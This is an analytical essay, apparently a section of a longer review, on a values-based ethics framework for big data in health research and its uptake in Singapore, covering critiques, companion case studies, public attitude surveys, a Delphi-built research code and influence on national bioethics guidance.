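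The evidence on loss of skill is thinner still. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (2026) warns that trainees who use AI simply to get answers may become worse at forming their own diagnoses. It draws partly on viewpoint and survey papers, which can show that teachers are worried but not that trainees have lost any skill. If the teachers are right, the loss of skill would undermine the main safeguard in the intensive care case, because a doctor with little practice in judging survival unaided is poorly placed to overrule the app.

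### Lozano's criticism

Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, finds the method "very interesting" but criticizes it for assuming that people make moral decisions by reasoning through steps. Lozano also argues that it lacks a solid normative foundation, meaning a justification for why decisions reached this way should bind anyone. In retelling the intensive care case, Lozano adds respect for patient autonomy to the aims a decision-maker should start from, which suggests that its absence from the five values is noticeable.

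The first criticism draws on psychological research suggesting that people often judge intuitively and find reasons afterwards. This does not show that a stepwise method is bad, since a tendency to judge too quickly is a good reason to slow people down. Lozano accepts that such research describes how people judge and does not settle how they should. But it does cast doubt on written reasons. If the head of the unit liked the app from the start, the reasons she writes under the four headings may defend that preference rather than explain what led her to it.

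Lozano turns to discourse ethics to supply the missing foundation. In this theory, associated with the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel, Jürgen Habermas and Adela Cortina, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a free discussion among equals. For clinical software, this would mean involving the people it affects from the planning stage onwards, so that experts do not decide alone.

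Xafis and colleagues deliberately avoided giving the Framework a foundation of this kind. They describe a good framework as driven by problems, not theory, and they wanted users to proceed without getting "bogged down in theoretical disputes". Discourse ethics is itself a disputed theory, so a hospital that adopted it would gain a foundation that some of its staff reject. Discourse ethics is also hard to apply to intensive care, where many patients cannot take part in any discussion and someone else has to guess what they would have accepted.

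Still, Lozano has identified a gap that the Framework can already fill with engagement, one of its 16 values. Lysaght and colleagues did not select it. If they had, the head of the unit would have had to consult former patients and bereaved families before deciding, whatever theory she held.

### Four other cases

Schaefer, Tai and Sun (2019), in *Precision Medicine and Big Data*, imagine a hospital that plans to sequence its patients' whole genomes as part of routine care and is deciding whether to share the data with outside researchers. They select harm minimisation, justice, public benefit, transparency, engagement and reflexivity. Refusing to share would best protect patients from a breach but hold back research that could prevent harm to others. For illustration, they set out an argument for sharing, on the grounds that security measures can keep the risk low and few people could interpret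 leaked genomes well enough to discriminate against anyone. They call this argument "not decisive", partly because genetic analysis may become easier, and say that a hospital that shares should review its policy periodically.

*Real-world Data to Generate Evidence About Healthcare Interventions* (Lipworth 2019) describes a case in which a drug company wants to pay a health service's clinicians to study the company's hepatitis C medicine using the service's records, which number more than 500,000. An ethics committee worries that the company could influence which records the researchers include or whether they publish unfavourable results. The committee's values are integrity, public benefit, reflexivity, transparency and accountability. It approves the study on eleven conditions, including public registration of the protocol, checks by researchers without industry funding, and publication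 of the results whether or not they favour the drug. This is the most practical of the cases, because the committee recognises that it cannot enforce integrity and sets conditions that an auditor can verify.

In *Big Data and Public-Private Partnerships in Healthcare and Research*, Ballantyne and Stewart (2019) examine a real decision by Britain's National Health Service (NHS), which in 2015 gave Google's AI company DeepMind 1.6 million identifiable medical records to test Streams, an app for detecting acute kidney disease. The records covered matters such as abortions, overdoses and HIV, and the NHS shared them without patients' consent or approval from a research ethics committee. Ballantyne and Stewart use the values of public benefit, stewardship, transparency and engagement to assess whether the NHS looked after the data responsibly. They accept that Streams was a success and that clinicians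 who used it reported better detection. But they find that the partners moved too fast for proper consultation, and that slower negotiations might have given the NHS part-ownership of the app.

Laurie (2019), in *Cross-Sectoral Big Data*, invents a charity, the Veteris Foundation, that collects health data from wearable devices. It plans to give them to people over 65, link the data to medical and social care records, and open the linked data to researchers. Laurie selects nine values: privacy, public benefit, proportionality, stewardship, transparency, reasonableness, accountability, engagement and trustworthiness. The paper mainly offers questions for the charity and its partners, and advice on telling real legal obstacles from imagined ones. This may help an organisation that has not yet formed a proposal, but the paper reaches no verdict on the charity's plan and shows little about how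 to balance the values when they conflict.

### Which values the papers use

| Paper | Substantive values | Procedural values |
|---|---|---|
| Xafis and Labude | Autonomy, justice, privacy, public benefit | Accountability, transparency, trustworthiness |
| Schaefer and colleagues | Harm minimisation, justice, public benefit | Engagement, reflexivity, transparency |
| Lipworth | Integrity, public benefit | Accountability, reflexivity, transparency |
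| Lysaght and colleagues | Integrity, justice, public benefit | Accountability, transparency |
| Ballantyne and Stewart | Public benefit, stewardship | Engagement, transparency |
| Laurie | Privacy, proportionality, public benefit, stewardship | Accountability, engagement, reasonableness, transparency, trustworthiness |

All six papers select public benefit and transparency, and four select accountability. Autonomy and harm minimisation appear on one list each. These counts are only a rough guide to importance, because the group designed the papers to complement each other. Ballantyne and Stewart, for example, consider privacy relevant but leave it to other papers.

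No paper selects solidarity, even though Xafis and colleagues wrote that themes of justice and solidarity "will recur throughout the Framework". It would have been relevant to at least two of the papers' examples. In the insurance example, people with good prospects would pay less only because insurers had stopped pooling their risks with everyone else's, and solidarity is the most obvious reason to object. Schaefer and colleagues describe a cholesterol treatment that researchers developed using many people's genetic data. The treatment then cost between $5,000 and $14,000 a year, so few of those people could expect to get it. Schaefer and colleagues discuss this as a matter of fairness. Solidarity would add the question of what the people who gain from shared data owe to those who supplied it.

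Consistency is the other value that no paper selects, perhaps because each works through a single case. Two of the cases, read together, show why it matters. Xafis and Labude put the records of 2,000 inpatients behind restricted access because someone might re-identify the patients. Lipworth's committee expects researchers to share de-identified patient records publicly unless they make a strong case against it, and privacy is not among its values. There may be a good reason for the difference, but neither paper gives one, and a hospital that used both as models would have to find one itself.

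## Later studies, use and influence (2020–2026)

The six papers of 2019 contain many assumptions about what patients and the public would accept, and Lysaght and several colleagues spent the next few years asking them what they thought. Three of their studies concern precision medicine, which uses genetic and other data to fit treatment to individual patients. Singapore launched a ten-year national programme for it in 2020. Five of the Framework's twelve authors (Lysaght, Schaefer, Tai, Xafis and Angela Ballantyne) worked on all three studies.

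### What people in Singapore would share, and with whom

The seven focus groups in 2019 had 62 participants. Five groups met in English, one in Mandarin and one in Malay. Participants watched videos about genes, precision medicine and the risk of a data breach, then talked for at least 90 minutes. Most were willing to share de-identified data with university and hospital researchers, in Singapore and abroad, if the research was worthwhile and the data were secure.

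Participants had recent reasons to worry about security. Intruders had accessed 1.6 million patient records at SingHealth, one of Singapore's three public healthcare groups, and somebody had leaked more than 14,000 names from the national HIV registry. Participants often raised both cases without prompting, and they recognised that no system is completely safe. Many still named the Ministry of Health as a body they would trust with the data, although some knew it had been responsible for data in those breaches. They disagreed about consent. Some insisted that researchers ask them before sharing any data, while many others would leave the decision to an institution they trusted. They also suggested a body to oversee data sharing, which in the Framework's terms is a request for accountability.

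A market research firm recruited the participants through sites such as Facebook, and about 85% had a diploma or a degree. *Who is watching the watchdog?* credits them with a sophisticated understanding of the risks, but they kept returning to identifiable data after the facilitators had explained that the data would be de-identified. This makes it hard to be sure which kind of sharing they supported. Ong, Ling and colleagues (2021) warn in *Perceptions of 'Precision' and 'Personalised' Medicine in Singapore and Associated Ethical Issues* that programmes describe this kind of medicine in different ways, which may also confuse people and weaken their trust.

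The team surveyed 1,000 citizens and permanent residents at home to find out how common such views were. Lysaght, Ballantyne and colleagues (2021) report in *Trust and Trade-Offs in Sharing Data for Precision Medicine* that 64% would share de-identified data for research that an ethics board had approved, even without being asked again before each study. The most common reason the other 36% gave was that they wanted control at all times.

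The main part of the survey was a conjoint analysis, which measures what people will give up to get something else. Respondents repeatedly compared three imaginary arrangements that differed in who would use the data, for what purpose, how sensitive the data were and what kind of consent people gave. The researchers estimated that the user accounted for 39.5% of the influence on respondents' choices, the purpose for 28.5%, the sensitivity of the data for 19.5% and the kind of consent for 12.6%. They also estimated how many people would accept particular arrangements. The ranges below cover different kinds of consent and data.

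| User of the data | Would accept use for health research | Would accept use for quality improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | 76–88% | 62–76% |
| Hospitals | 71–85% | 52–74% |
| Universities and research institutes | 48–66% | 33–51% |
| Drug and biotech companies | 31–49% | 20–35% |
| Private insurers | 14–27% | 9–18% |

Most people rejected commercial uses whoever the user was, from 62% for government agencies to 98% for insurers.

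Xafis and colleagues had warned that people who accept a university's use of their records may object to a company's, and these figures show how large the difference can be. The figures also make Lipworth's hepatitis C case seem harder, because in that case a drug company pays for research on a health service's records. If people there felt as Singaporeans do, fewer than half might accept a drug company's use of the data, even for health research. Some people might be reassured that the health service's own clinicians would do the work, but the committee would have to ask them.

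The low figure for consent shows that the type of consent mattered less to people than who would use the data, but it doesn't show that they would be happy to go without consent. In a conjoint analysis, a feature looks important if switching between its options changes people's choices a lot, so the result depends on which options the researchers offer. The users in this survey ranged from government agencies to private insurers. The consent options were consent for every study, consent for some studies, and one-time consent for all studies, so nobody could choose an arrangement in which researchers never asked.

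One-time consent was also significantly less acceptable than the other two types in every scenario. The difference matters little in practice for government agencies, which most people accept regardless, but for universities, the type of consent and the type of data together could determine whether a majority accepts health research.

Trust in overseas universities was, surprisingly, more closely linked to trust in private insurers and drug companies (a correlation of 0.77 in both cases) than to trust in Singapore's public institutions. The focus groups had been comfortable with overseas researchers, so this may reflect how little survey respondents know about an unnamed foreign university. Still, a hospital that plans to send data abroad shouldn't assume that people who trust it will also trust the recipient.

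The interviews took seven minutes on average, and the researchers could only estimate the response rate, at 32% to 43%. People who open the door to an interviewer may be more trusting than those who don't. The researchers drew their themes from what the focus groups said, then based the survey on those themes and on an American questionnaire. Neither the focus groups nor the survey started from the Framework's values.

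*Sharing precision medicine data with private industry* (2022), by Ballantyne, Lysaght and colleagues, reports the results of a citizens' jury, in which members of the public heard evidence and discussed it before giving an answer. Lysaght and colleagues later cited this jury and the paper by Ong and colleagues as evidence that Singaporeans are concerned about a fair distribution of benefits and burdens, and regard consent as necessary but not sufficient. That supports the narrower reading of the survey. A jury is also better than a survey for examining conditional questions, such as what a company would have to promise in return for data, because jurors have time to ask questions and change their minds. But a jury is too small to show how many other people would agree.

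### Turning the values into a code

In 2022 Lysaght took the Framework's 16 values to a panel of people who work with health data or represent patients. She was the only Framework author involved. The panel's task was to produce an ethical code for researchers in Singapore who develop digital health technologies, such as wearable devices, and who may send sensitive data to partners abroad.

The researchers used a modified Policy Delphi, in which a panel gives its views over several rounds and members need not agree by the end. They interviewed 28 panellists and used the interviews to draft three to five statements for each value. All 28 then rated the statements for desirability and feasibility. At a workshop in October 2022, 20 of them refined and voted on the statements, with a threshold of 70%. The researchers took this to mean 13 of the 19 people present at any one time, which is just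 over 68%.

The panel kept 14 of the 16 values, including solidarity and consistency, which none of the six companion papers had selected. It renamed justice "Fairness and Equality" and moved the idea of repairing harm from justice to harm minimisation. It dropped reasonableness because the proposed statements added little to the other values, and privacy because autonomy and harm minimisation seemed to cover it.

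Lysaght and colleagues partly attribute the removal of privacy to local culture. They say people in Singapore worry more about fairness, transparency and accountability, and largely accept a level of state surveillance that many Europeans and North Americans would not. I don't find this a convincing explanation of the vote. The panel's own reason was overlap, and the final code still includes an instruction for researchers to protect privacy. The 2021 survey paper, which Lysaght also led, had called the assumption that Asian cultures put less weight on liberty and consent "contestable and not well-supported empirically". The workshop is also hard to treat as a sample of Singaporean opinion. Five of the original 28 panellists represented patients and other data contributors, and only one of those five attended. The researchers think the others may have stayed away because the workshop was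 on a weekday.

Researchers, whom the code is meant to guide, were the largest group at the workshop, with eight of the 20 places. The organisers had also asked for statements that researchers could realistically follow. This probably explains why some of the standards are modest. Under public benefit, for example, researchers must use data with the intention of benefiting patients, populations or health systems. Nobody can guarantee that a study will help anyone, but a code could ask for more than intention, such as a plausible account of who would benefit and how. The focus groups had made the social value of research a condition of their support, and an intention alone might not satisfy them.

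The panel was more specific about which data are sensitive. It agreed on three tiers, and Lysaght and colleagues proposed a rule of consent for each:

- **Highly sensitive data**, such as a named person's HIV status, mental health diagnosis or genome, would require explicit informed consent.
- **Potentially sensitive data**, which include de-identified records from the top tier, would require broad consent and approval by an ethics board.
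- **Non-sensitive data**, such as de-identified records of common diseases, could be used without consent if an ethics board agreed and the law allowed it.

One panellist voted against placing genetic data in the top tier because genetic results seemed no more sensitive than other medical records, and two abstained. The panel also failed to agree on adoption status, which one member thought highly sensitive in Asian families. A dataset's tier can also change, because linking two harmless datasets may reveal something sensitive, so somebody has to keep reassessing the data.

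For a data access committee, these tiers are easier to apply than a list of 16 values. In the case of Dr A's 2,000 inpatients, whose de-identified records might fall into the middle tier, they would have focused attention on whether the patients' consent was broad enough. But the panel developed the tiers without following the Framework's six steps. It used the Framework as a list of topics, and that list influenced the result. Lysaght and colleagues acknowledge that consent is less prominent in the code partly because the Framework had not included it as a separate value.

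They recommended testing the tiers with research participants and the wider public before the code was put into effect. The work was part of Future Health Technologies, a joint research programme between Singapore and the Swiss university ETH Zurich. According to a National University of Singapore profile, Lysaght led the programme's project on health data governance under a grant for 2020 to 2025. Lysaght was also an investigator on an Australian project about access to stem cell treatments, which ran from 2021 to 2024.

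### Citations and Laurie's later work on trust

By about early 2024, PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, listed 18 works that cite the Framework. Seven came from the same 2019 issue of the journal, and three others shared at least one author with the Framework. The remaining eight were by other people, on subjects as varied as the opioid epidemic, sleep trackers and the environmental impact of research. The list omits the Delphi study of October 2023, so the true number is higher. Citations are also weak evidence of use, since someone may cite the Framework for its definition of big data without ever looking at the six steps.

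One of the 18, *Proxies of Trustworthiness* (2024), expands on the Framework's brief treatment of trustworthiness. Harvey and Laurie, the latter a former co-chair of the Framework's working group, ask how health researchers can keep the public's trust when their plans and methods keep changing. The Framework defines trustworthiness as deserving trust, but they point out that people may distrust an institution that deserves trust and may trust a skilled fraudster. They conclude that an institution cannot "build" trust, because trust comes from other people. It can only act in ways that give people good reasons to trust it.

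Harvey and Laurie call consent forms, anonymisation and transparency "proxies of trustworthiness", ways institutions try to show that they deserve trust. A proxy can fail even when everyone behaves well. Suppose a patient signs a consent form and the researchers later change their plans. Unable to contact the patient, they ask an ethics board to approve the change. They have acted responsibly, but the patient trusted them to do what the form said, and the board's approval cannot show that the patient would have trusted them with the new plan. Harvey and Laurie want institutions to judge each proxy by the values that researchers and participants share, such as respect, privacy and the reduction of harm.

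Harvey and Laurie's account explains more clearly what was wrong in Dr A's case. The restricted-access repository is a good proxy, but the inpatients had entrusted their data to Dr A's own team, so on their view the arrangement could be ethically careful and still not honour the trust the patients had given. Their approach resembles the Framework in judging practices by shared values instead of fixed rules. Because Laurie contributed to both, the resemblance is weak evidence that the Framework has influenced anyone outside the original group.

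### The Bioethics Advisory Committee

Singapore's national guidance provides better evidence of influence. In May 2023, the Bioethics Advisory Committee, which advises on the ethics of biomedical research, asked for public comments on a long paper titled *Ethical, Legal and Social Issues Arising from Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*. The paper says it is intended to "complement" other guidance, and names the Framework as an example. It also cites the Framework for the three features of big data, the idea that researchers show respect through good communication, and the meaning of proportionality. Its definition of volume begins with "the sheer quantity of data", a phrase that also appears in the National University of Singapore's booklet on the Framework.

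The committee also divides its principles into substantive and procedural ones. It defines substantive principles much as the Framework does, but cites no source for the definition. Its account of engagement is also similar to the Framework's.

But the committee did not adopt the Framework's list. Its own substantive principles are respect for persons, solidarity, justice, proportionality and sustainability, and it refers readers to its existing principles for an account of them. The Framework treats respect for persons as a background consideration and does not include sustainability among its 16 values. The committee also gives more direction about conflicts than the Framework does. It says that solidarity can justify letting the public interest override individual interests in some circumstances, such as public health research, and letting consent requirements give way when the risk is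 minimal and there are suitable safeguards. A committee using the Framework could reach the same conclusion, but it would have to argue for it each time.

The two projects had people in common. Patrick Tan, who chaired the committee's review group, had been an outside reader of the Framework. The co-chair, Kee Yuan Ngiam, had co-written the paper on AI in clinical decisions with Lysaght, and Laurie was also a member. Three more of the 13 members worked at the centre that ran SHAPES. These connections may explain how the group learned of the Framework, but alone they would prove little. Together with the citations, they suggest that the Framework supplied some definitions and explanations, while the committee kept its own principles.

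The committee published its final report on 21 February 2025 after considering the consultation responses, according to a note by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Bioethics Advisory Committee releases report on ethical use of big data* (2025). The consultation paper was an adapted version of the advisory report, so the final text may well treat the Framework similarly.

Any influence on Singapore's guidelines for AI in healthcare is harder to establish. The Ministry of Health, the Health Sciences Authority and the public health system's IT agency produced the guidelines in 2021 for developers and hospitals. Their recommendations include testing software on representative data, regularly reviewing its safety and investigating harm to patients. Lysaght and colleagues had raised some of the same concerns in 2019, especially about biased data, but so had many others. The Bioethics Advisory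 Committee mentions the guidelines and the Framework side by side, but this doesn't show that one shaped the other.

### Use by committees

The people who developed the Framework tried to get it into practice by holding two online workshops in January 2021, where attendees applied it to a case and discussed the values involved. All six facilitators, including Lysaght, had co-written it. Some of them were also in a position to recommend it to colleagues. Lysaght, for example, had sat on the oversight board of a national network of tissue and data collections since 2018 and joined SingHealth's research ethics and compliance council in 2020.

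Even so, there appears to be no public record of an ethics board or data access committee using the six steps to decide a real request. Some may have used them without leaving a public record, since such committees rarely publish their deliberations and a member who had attended a workshop might use the method without naming it. There also appears to be no published evaluation of whether the Framework changes decisions, improves the reasons people give or makes the outcome more acceptable to those affected.

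According to the National University of Singapore, SHAPES convened another international working group in 2023, this time on AI, which has produced academic papers and a guidance document for biomedical research. The organisers of the 2021 workshops could easily have learned more about the older six-step method by giving several groups the same case and keeping their written reasons. This would have shown how often people using the method reached the same decision, and whether those who disagreed could explain why.
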